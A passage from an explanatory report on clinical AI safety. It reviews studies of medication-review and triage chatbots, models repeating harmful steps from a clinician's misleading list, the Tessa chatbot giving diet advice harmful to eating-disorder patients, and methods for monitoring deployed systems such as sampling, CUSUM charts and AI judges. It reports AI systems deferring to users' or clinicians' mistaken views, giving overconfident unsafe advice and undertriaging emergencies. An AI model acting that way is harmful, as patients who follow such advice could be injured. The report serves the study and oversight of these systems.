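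An experienced clinician who reviewed the output found that 206 of the patients had a problem that needed action. The system had flagged all 206, and had wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. By that measure it looks excellent. Yet it got everything right, meaning both the problems and the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

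| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without asking a specialist whether the patient's serious illness might return |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Took two strengths of ramipril, which together made up the intended dose, for a duplicate |
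| False facts | 25 | Stated that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so connecting the system to a reliable drug database would fix a small part of the problem. In many of the other failures, the system recommended a definite change. These look like errors of commission, but the system had usually missed a step, such as consulting the specialist, considering the current goals of treatment for a frail 80-year-old woman, or arranging the next contraceptive before making a change. The system had no access to doctors' free-text notes, which might have supplied some of the context, but the clinician noticed the errors using the same coded records.

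The clinician also graded the harm that each failure would have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it. On the World Health Organization's harm scale, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm because the system advised immediately stopping verapamil, which the patient was taking to control their heart rate. Nobody acted on any of this advice, so these grades are predictions. A single clinician made them after seeing the system's answers and before forming an independent view, which probably made the system look better than it was.

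The answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test, the system flagged more than a third of the patients it had first cleared. A smaller OpenAI model and two Google models, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, scored lower. All of these models date from 2025, and the study covers nothing newer.

### Undertriage and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the announcement from their hospital system, Mount Sinai, describes 60 written cases. Three physicians had determined the right level of urgency for each case. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of every case, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and obstacles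 to care such as a lack of insurance.

The product undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies. Medical Economics reported that the product also sent nearly 65% of people with non-urgent complaints to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

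The 51.6% is based on only 64 of the study's 960 conversations. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found only four cases in the released data for which "emergency department now" was the sole right answer. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, so the figure excludes the strokes and allergic reactions. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers recommended care that was not urgent enough. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 28 of the 32 asthma conversations but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis.

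The product was not available in Australia, where the team works, so they gave the original cases to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original wording, the models had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, and they undertriaged the four emergencies in 17% of answers. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's ordinary language and let the models reply freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the reworded cases with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

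Much of the increase comes from the grading. Every free reply counted as undertriage advised the patient to be seen soon, typically the same day, and many also said to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home glucose test came back high. Graders had to reduce this advice to one letter, and they chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. Three of the models chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

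For these reasons, 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often the product fails people in real use, but that doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health undertriaged only one of the four emergencies when each was presented without the added circumstances. But for the asthma case without test results, this plain version was the only one of 16 for which it advised emergency care. The physician who audited the retest doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, since someone who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses may be safe to see a doctor later that day. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about that, but a reply that describes early respiratory failure and then advises waiting is harder to defend.

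OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company has also said that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, and by that standard undertriage would hardly count as a failure. Its first objection has some force, because the test ruled out the follow-up questions a real conversation allows. But real conversations can also go worse than tests. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an earlier study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell dramatically when ordinary people supplied the information. Some users left out symptoms or misread the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single word.

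### The question that nobody asks

When a patient's account is vague, a good triage nurse asks questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models do the same. It rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues so that the patient's information arrives in stages, and classified the model's reply at each stage as asking for more information, advising self-care, recommending an ordinary appointment or recommending urgent care. Eleven models were tested on 269 of these stages. When the model should have asked for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so without also recommending care, even though the prompt had told the models to be brief and safe.

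In the researchers' example, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT-5.5 replied with advice to sit down and sip water, a long list of symptoms that should prompt an emergency call, some common causes, and finally four questions. Each part of the reply is medically sensible, but a dizzy person reading it on a phone might not know what to do next and might never reach the questions.

Newer models seem to undertriage less, though the evidence is thin. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, examined 50 high-risk answers from each model and found undertriage in four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that, by the company's own measures, the share of health replies with a flagged factual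 problem fell by 71% in two months. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that the company's free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performs about as well as its most advanced models on OpenAI's own health tests.

Fewer factual errors would not have helped most of the patients in the NHS study, because their problems were of other kinds. OpenAI began offering the health product to US users generally in July 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither the Australian retest nor the respiratory comparison tested that product, and both used general models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

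### Advice that follows the doctor

A clinician can introduce errors into an AI's advice, even though having a clinician check that advice is the usual remedy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models ran at several settings that allow more or less reasoning before the answer, for a total of 21 variants. Each model first worked through the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. Some lists came from an expert, while others lacked the true diagnosis and included steps that could hurt the patient.

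The misleading list made 14 of the 21 variants significantly less likely to include the right diagnosis. The average loss was 5.4 percentage points, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The models also repeated many of the harmful steps:

| Model | Steps that could cause severe harm | Steps that could cause death |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% repeated | 78% repeated |
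| GPT-5, high reasoning | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 31% | 11% |

By contrast, an expert's list improved the models' diagnoses by 20.4 points on average. This gain is less useful than it looks because it arises when the doctor has already listed the right diagnosis. A doctor who is wrong needs the second opinion more, but is more likely to see their own mistake repeated as if it were an independent analysis.

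Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models they tried, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment's design suggests that a simpler precaution is to get the software's answer before offering one's own.

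Patients and their families can also influence a model's advice. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and was especially inconsistent when the message included someone's reassuring view of the symptoms.

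### Counselling

Agreeing with the patient is even more dangerous in counselling, because the belief the patient wants confirmed may be part of the illness. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had recommended cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weighing oneself every week. Many doctors would give that advice to an overweight adult, but it can worsen an eating disorder. A counsellor would have questioned the wish to lose weight instead of helping with it.

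Tessa's designers originally wrote its replies in advance. A randomised trial with about 700 women provided good evidence for this version, as those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI, which composes new replies. The trial had therefore tested a different product from the one that gave the diet advice, although both were called Tessa.

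Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, used generative AI from the start. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared four weeks of Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more with Therabot, and depression scores fell by about half on average. Staff monitored the conversations throughout. They stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety, for instance after talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had written.

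The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than waiting. It doesn't show what would have happened in those 28 conversations without supervision, or how Therabot compares with a therapist. It also isn't evidence for general chatbots, which weren't designed for treatment. The FDA had not authorised any mental health devices built on generative AI when its advisers discussed them in November 2025.

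OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, Medical Economics reported. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show such users a banner with a crisis line number. In Ramaswamy's study, the banner appeared in only four of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts, according to Healthcare Brew. According to Mount Sinai's account, the banner was less reliable when patients described a specific plan than in lower-risk cases.

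*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports better results for newer systems, at least when the user's message contains every relevant fact. Across 112 written cases, the 15 chatbots together undertriaged emergencies 23 times. They expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, including all 23 of these, so a rule that passes only low-confidence cases to a human would have caught none of them.

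### From test cases to patients

The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents wrongly lists the test of ChatGPT Health as an "AI Incident", on the ground that use of the product had led to harm. Software wrote the entry, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*. The study used written cases, and no patients took part. It found advice that could hurt someone who followed it, but it could not show whether anyone had followed such advice and been harmed. Wu and colleagues likewise warn against reading their percentages as rates of harm in clinics.

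Claims of harm to real patients have begun to reach the courts. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. The suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 4o. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a second suit, about advice on a man's mental health treatment.

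These are allegations so far. To judge Winters' case, an investigator would need the whole conversation, including what he told the chatbot and what he left out. They would also need to estimate whether he would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and whether going earlier would have prevented the emergency.

The best evidence about real patients comes from primary care clinics in Nairobi, where software based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' decisions. Normand and colleagues summarise a first study of 39,849 visits, in which clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the researchers detected no case where its advice had caused harm. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that a later trial of nearly the same system, which randomised patients or clinicians in groups, again found better treatment plans. But the quality of a plan is a surrogate measure,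 and the trial found no statistically significant fall in the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

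## Detecting harm while a system is in use

A trial follows a clinical system for weeks or months under close supervision. After it ends, whoever runs the system has to notice any harm, while the patients, the software and the surrounding care keep changing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of American hospitals that use predictive AI, software that estimates a patient's risk of some event. In the survey, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, including 58% that did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know, so very few answered no. But "evaluation or monitoring" could mean anything from a daily check to a single look at the figures.

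The number of systems to monitor is growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Advice on monitoring is therefore based mostly on statistical reasoning and the experience of individual hospitals.

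### Running silently before launch

In a silent trial, the software processes real patients' data as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the output and treat everyone as usual. Researchers later compare the output with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The program being tested used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The program scored 0.90 on images held back from its original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed when only 136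 were.

The infants in the trial were younger than those in the original data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but adjusting for them barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored about 0.91 on another group of patients. The faulty version had not influenced any child's care.

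Doctors would soon have noticed a program that flagged every kidney, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would have been much harder to notice in daily practice. A silent trial can detect a decline of that size if researchers check the output against what was actually wrong with the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 studies and found that relatively few reported such checks. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

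Even a careful silent trial cannot show what happens when people act on the output, which doctors may trust too much and patients may misread. The problem is worse for a system that delivers treatment. An insulin algorithm running silently would calculate each dose from glucose levels that its earlier doses had not affected. A chatbot can hardly run silently, because what the patient writes next depends on its last reply.

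### Reviewing a sample of decisions

After launch, clinicians can read some of the system's decisions and judge whether each was safe. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a month and 10 of them are unsafe. If clinicians review a random 5%, each unsafe decision has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. The chance that all ten go unreviewed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the clinicians have only a 40% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing 10% of decisions raises that chance to 65%. Raising it to 95% would take about 2,600 reviews a month.

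A sample with no unsafe decisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate of unsafe decisions is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 500 reviews with no unsafe decisions, the bound is 0.6%. In this example of 10,000 decisions a month, that is 60 unsafe decisions, six times the true number. Lowering the bound to the true rate of 10 in 10,000 would take 3,000 reviews with no unsafe decisions.

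If reviewers check 5% of decisions each month, the chance that they have found at least one unsafe decision passes 95% after six months. By then the service has made 60 unsafe decisions, and the reviewers have seen about three. Results from different months can be combined only if the system stays the same. Where a programme reviews decisions in phases, as Utah's prescription pilot does, finding no unsafe decisions in an early phase is no evidence that a later software update is safe.

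All these figures assume that reviewers recognise an unsafe decision when they see one. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, on simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error. 75% of the physicians missed it. If reviewers also missed three errors in four, a 5% sample would expose a problem in only 12% of months, and the upper bound after a clean sample would be 12/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Reviewers who are looking for errors should do better than physicians answering messages, and a programme can measure how many errors they miss by slipping known ones into the sample.

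Reviewers can also concentrate on the patients most at risk. Suppose eight of the ten unsafe decisions concern the 1,000 patients with kidney disease. If 400 of the 500 reviews go to that group, the chance of finding at least one unsafe decision rises from 40% to 98%. But if all ten are among the other 9,000 patients, the chance falls to 11%. A sensible programme therefore also reviews a random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone guessing correctly which patients are most at risk.

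### Agreement between clinicians

When a reviewer disagrees with the system, the reviewer may be wrong, or the case may have more than one reasonable answer. An agreement rate therefore means little unless we know how often clinicians agree with each other. Suppose the system agrees with the reviewing clinician on 85% of prescription renewals. If two clinicians independently judge the same renewals and agree on 95%, the system is clearly worse than a colleague would be. If they agree on 84%, the system disagrees with clinicians no more often than they disagree with each other.

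Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise hospitals to compare a tool with current human decisions when they test it before launch. That comparison provides a baseline only if at least two clinicians judge some of the same cases. They should also judge them before seeing the system's answer, whereas the clinician in the NHS study of medication reviews saw it first.

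High agreement can also hide a useless system. If clinicians approve 90% of renewals, software that approves every request will agree with them 90% of the time and never stop an unsafe one. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the system and the clinician each approve 90% of requests, they agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.17, while 95% gives 0.72. For the software that approves everything, chance agreement is 90% and kappa is zero.

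Kappa gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as a deadly one, so reviewers need to read the disagreements as well as count them. No measure of agreement can expose a mistake that the software and the clinicians both make.

### Reports from staff and patients

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families are less likely to report harm from AI because they can't see most of the tools hospitals use. A patient has to suspect that a decision was wrong before reporting it, and has to know that software was involved for the report to reach the right people. The users who reported the eating disorder chatbot Tessa knew they were talking to a chatbot and could see that its advice was harmful. If triage software moves a patient down a waiting list, the patient notices only a long wait, and any complaint will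 be about that.

Staff face a similar difficulty. MedStar lets them mark a safety report as possibly involving AI, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for the problem. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, is adding a similar flag. As Joyce and colleagues describe the process, a clinician who knows about AI joins the usual review of each flagged event. Dashboards then track the number of events by severity, tool and location, adjusted for how much each tool is used. The flag still depends on someone suspecting the software, which a hospital could avoid by automatically recording which program and version was used in each decision.

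A service that receives few reports of harm may still be unsafe. If one in fifty unsafe decisions leads to a report, a service that makes ten unsafe decisions a month will receive a report about once every five months. National databases that collect these reports miss the same unreported decisions. Asking patients is more reliable than waiting for them to complain. For example, a service could phone a random sample of patients a week after the decision to find out whether they got worse or sought care elsewhere.

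Reports are still useful because they can reveal harms nobody thought to look for. Joyce and colleagues particularly want hospitals to collect reports of near misses, which are often more common than injuries and can expose the same weakness before anyone is hurt. They also suggest a simple button for flagging odd outputs, since staff may not fill in a full safety report for something that only looked strange.

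### Automated checks

Software can check every decision instead of a sample. The simplest checks are fixed rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of drugs that a patient must not take together. They reliably catch the dangers that someone has written down.

Staff can also check for changes in the data. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends charting a model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of missing test results. This works even when the outcome won't be known for years. A change in the inputs is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that patients are being harmed, and harm can occur without one. The outputs are worth charting too. In Toronto, counting the kidneys the program flagged would have exposed the fault before anyone knew which ones were obstructed.

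A second AI model can also check the first one's decisions. Suppose it flags 80% of unsafe decisions and 2% of safe ones. In the service with ten unsafe decisions among 10,000, it would flag eight of them along with about 200 safe decisions. Reading these 208 decisions would be a much better use of clinicians' time than reading a random sample of 208, which would contain an unsafe decision in only about a fifth of months.

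It is hard to know whether the judge really catches 80%. Joyce and colleagues list "AI checking AI" among the possible methods but give no data on how well it works. The models that graded answers in the NOHARM benchmark worked from a list of actions rated by physicians, which a judge in daily use doesn't have. The judge may also miss the same harms as the system it checks, especially if both rely on the same incomplete record. If the record doesn't mention that a patient is pregnant, both models may approve a drug that could harm the baby.

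Reading a sample of the decisions that the judge has passed won't establish how often it misses errors, because only about two in 9,792 would be unsafe. Planting known errors is more practical. If the judge finds 80 of 100 planted errors, its operators have a fair estimate of how often it catches errors of those kinds, but not of other kinds.

### Noticing a gradual rise

Counts from any of these channels vary from week to week, so staff need a way to tell a real increase from chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does this by adding up small excesses over time. Suppose reviewers normally find two unsafe decisions a week and want to know quickly if the number rises to three. Each week they add the new count to a running score and subtract 2.5, halfway between two and three. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero so a long run of low counts cannot mask a later increase. They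 investigate when the score goes above 5.

| Week | Unsafe decisions found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.5 |

No single week looks alarming, because even if the true average were still two unsafe decisions a week, about one week in seven would have four or more. But there were 18 in the last five weeks, when the reviewers expected ten, and the chart responds to that excess.

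A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, measured this trade-off using births at a hospital in Bristol. Their charts tracked babies with a low Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition, five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers the normal rate was 0.60%, and the chart was meant to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With *p* as the normal rate, each birth changed the score by one of two amounts:

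- Low Apgar score: ln[1.5 ÷ (1 − *p* + 1.5*p*)], which is about +0.402
- Normal score: ln[1 ÷ (1 − *p* + 1.5*p*)], which is about −0.003

It therefore takes about 134 normal births to cancel one low score. With the limit at 1.0, simulations gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and detected a real 50% rise after 710 births. Raising the limit to 1.5 reduced false alarms to one every 4,420 births but delayed detection to 1,300 births. The hospital recorded about 1,970 births to first-time mothers in 2005. At that rate, the higher limit would give a false alarm every 27 months instead of every 11, but a 50% rise would go unnoticed for eight months instead of four. In those extra four months, about two more babies would have low scores than at the normal rate.

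When Sibanda and Sibanda applied the lower limit to the 2005 records, the chart gave two alarms for first-time mothers. They interpret both as periods of worse results, but at least one could easily have been a false alarm. There were 16 low scores that year when about 12 were expected, and chance would produce that many about 14% of the time. The evidence is stronger for all mothers together, with 27 low scores, ten more than expected.

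False alarms also increase with the number of charts. Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation. If each had one chart that gave one false alarm a year, staff would have about two to investigate every week, and they might stop taking alarms seriously. It makes sense to set low alarm limits for the systems that could kill someone and higher limits for the rest.

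### Linking decisions to health outcomes

To find out whether patients are better or worse off, the operator has to link each decision to what happened next, such as a hospital admission, a test result or a death. Even a perfect record of unsafe decisions doesn't show this. Linking decisions to outcomes can uncover errors of omission that nobody reported. For example, the people whom the retinal software wrongly cleared may turn up in eye clinics years later.

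By the time a harm is detected, the same fault may have harmed many other patients. Feng and colleagues regard this delay as one of the main obstacles to monitoring clinical AI. Some patients also disappear from the operator's records because they move away or seek care elsewhere. A raw count of bad outcomes also has no baseline to compare it with.

Even with good outcome data, operators may conclude that a harmful system is working well if they only check whether the model's predictions came true.

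### Predictions that come true by causing harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can happen with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, which means the hospital has withdrawn it from the very patients it was helping.

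The following numbers are invented to show the effect on 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| With the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |

When the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it expects to die, twenty more patients die, yet the model's measured accuracy improves. Before the change, 60% of the survivors and 40% of those who died had slow-growing tumours. Afterwards the shares are 75% and 33%, so tumour growth separates the two groups better. For a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

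A rising AUC can also be good news. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, its meaning depends on what the model predicts and who received treatment before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Treatment before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
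| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only if the model divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions exactly, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital launched without a proper evaluation. But their simulations suggest that the danger extends beyond unusual cases, because harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment had an ordinary effect, with gains of more than 0.1 in some cases.

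Checking calibration, by comparing predicted risks with actual rates, gives a better warning in this example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after launch cannot have been useful, because either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Useful and harmful models should therefore both become less well calibrated.

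Engineers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data, but in this case that would remove the warning without preventing the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A model estimates that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients die without it. After retraining on their records, the model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out because it never uses the machine on them.

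Some patients who are denied treatment in this way would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the patients died. In the records, these deaths look the same as deaths that treatment would have prevented. When clinicians make the final decision, a few may treat a patient despite the prediction, and those cases give some evidence of what treatment can do. There are no such cases when an autonomous system applies its threshold to everyone.

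The opposite mistake is to withdraw a system that looks inaccurate because doctors acted on its warnings and prevented the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have had the drop, and prompt treatment prevents 40 of those drops. Only 20 patients then have one, so 80 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms, and the model would look even less accurate if treatment prevented more drops.

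### Studies that would reveal the harm

Comparing patients' outcomes with and without the system avoids this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best design. Such a trial randomly assigns some clinicians or hospitals to use the system and others to work without it, then compares the outcomes of all their patients. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months where the model was not in use, compared with 20% where it was. The groups have to include every eligible patient, because the harm falls on those who were refused treatment.

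Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the software may have changed, as Balcarcel and colleagues point out. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is quicker. It would probably reveal a fall in survival from 40% to 20% if someone looked separately at patients with fast-growing tumours. But a smaller change could have many other causes, such as a new drug or a different mix of patients. As with TruDi, it helps if hospitals adopt the system at different times.

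*AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if the system had made the decisions. This can expose a bad policy before it reaches any patient. But it requires records in which similar patients received different treatments, and the hospital in the radiotherapy example had treated everyone.

Once a system is running, its operator can keep randomly assigning a small share of patients, say 5%, to usual care and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients. This is ethical only while there is real doubt about whether the system or usual care is better, but it keeps the comparison up to date as the software and the patients change. If usual care at the ECMO hospital had included the machine, such a comparison would also have shown whether transplant patients could now survive.

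A randomised comparison can miss rare harms. If serious harm affects 10 in 10,000 patients under usual care and 20 in 10,000 with the system, a trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cluster trial needs more because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. For harms this rare, reports and case reviews will often give the first warning.

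## Grading how serious a failure is

After a report or case review identifies an incident, someone has to grade its severity. That grade often determines who hears about the incident and how quickly. Three common scales come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), and the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). All three grade what happened to one patient, so they are poorly suited to software that can repeat the same error across thousands of patients.

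### Three severity scales

WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines five degrees of harm, based on the patient's symptoms, the treatment needed and how long the harm lasts. The framework acknowledges reasons to record these factors separately but combines them, as most existing scales did.

AHRQ measures "residual harm", the harm that remains after staff have discovered the incident and tried to limit its effects, according to AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023). It has a separate question about duration, added when AHRQ (2012) revised the scale, in which "permanent" means a year or more. The table takes AHRQ's wording for mild harm from LOINC's *LA21150-0*, an entry in a catalogue of standard codes for health data. The wording for moderate and severe harm comes from a state form based on similar definitions,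 the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*

| Grade | WHO: what happened to the patient | AHRQ: what harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no need for treatment | No harm |
| Mild | Mild symptoms and minimal or short-lived harm, with at most extra observation or minor treatment | Minimal symptoms or loss of function, or an injury that meant only extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay |
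| Moderate | A further procedure or treatment, a longer stay, or lasting harm | An injury that affects function or quality of life, but less than severely |
| Severe | Life-saving or major treatment, a shorter life expectancy, or major lasting harm | An injury that significantly interferes with function or quality of life |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward in the short term | Death |

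AHRQ also accepts "unknown" as an answer, and staff chose it for a quarter of the incidents in its database.

The index from NCC MERP (2022) covers only medication errors, but it divides them more finely:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | No error yet, but circumstances that could cause one |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient |
| C | An error that reached the patient and did no harm |
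| D | An error that reached the patient and required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Possible contribution to temporary harm that required treatment |
| F | Possible contribution to temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Possible contribution to permanent harm |
| H | An error that made life-sustaining treatment necessary |
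| I | Possible contribution to the patient's death |

A later letter doesn't always mean a worse outcome. Staff assign a category by answering a series of yes-or-no questions in NCC MERP's flow chart, where the question about life-sustaining treatment comes before the one about permanent harm. A patient who spends an hour on a ventilator and recovers fully is therefore in category H, while one who loses the sight of an eye is in category G.

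### A wrongly renewed blood thinner

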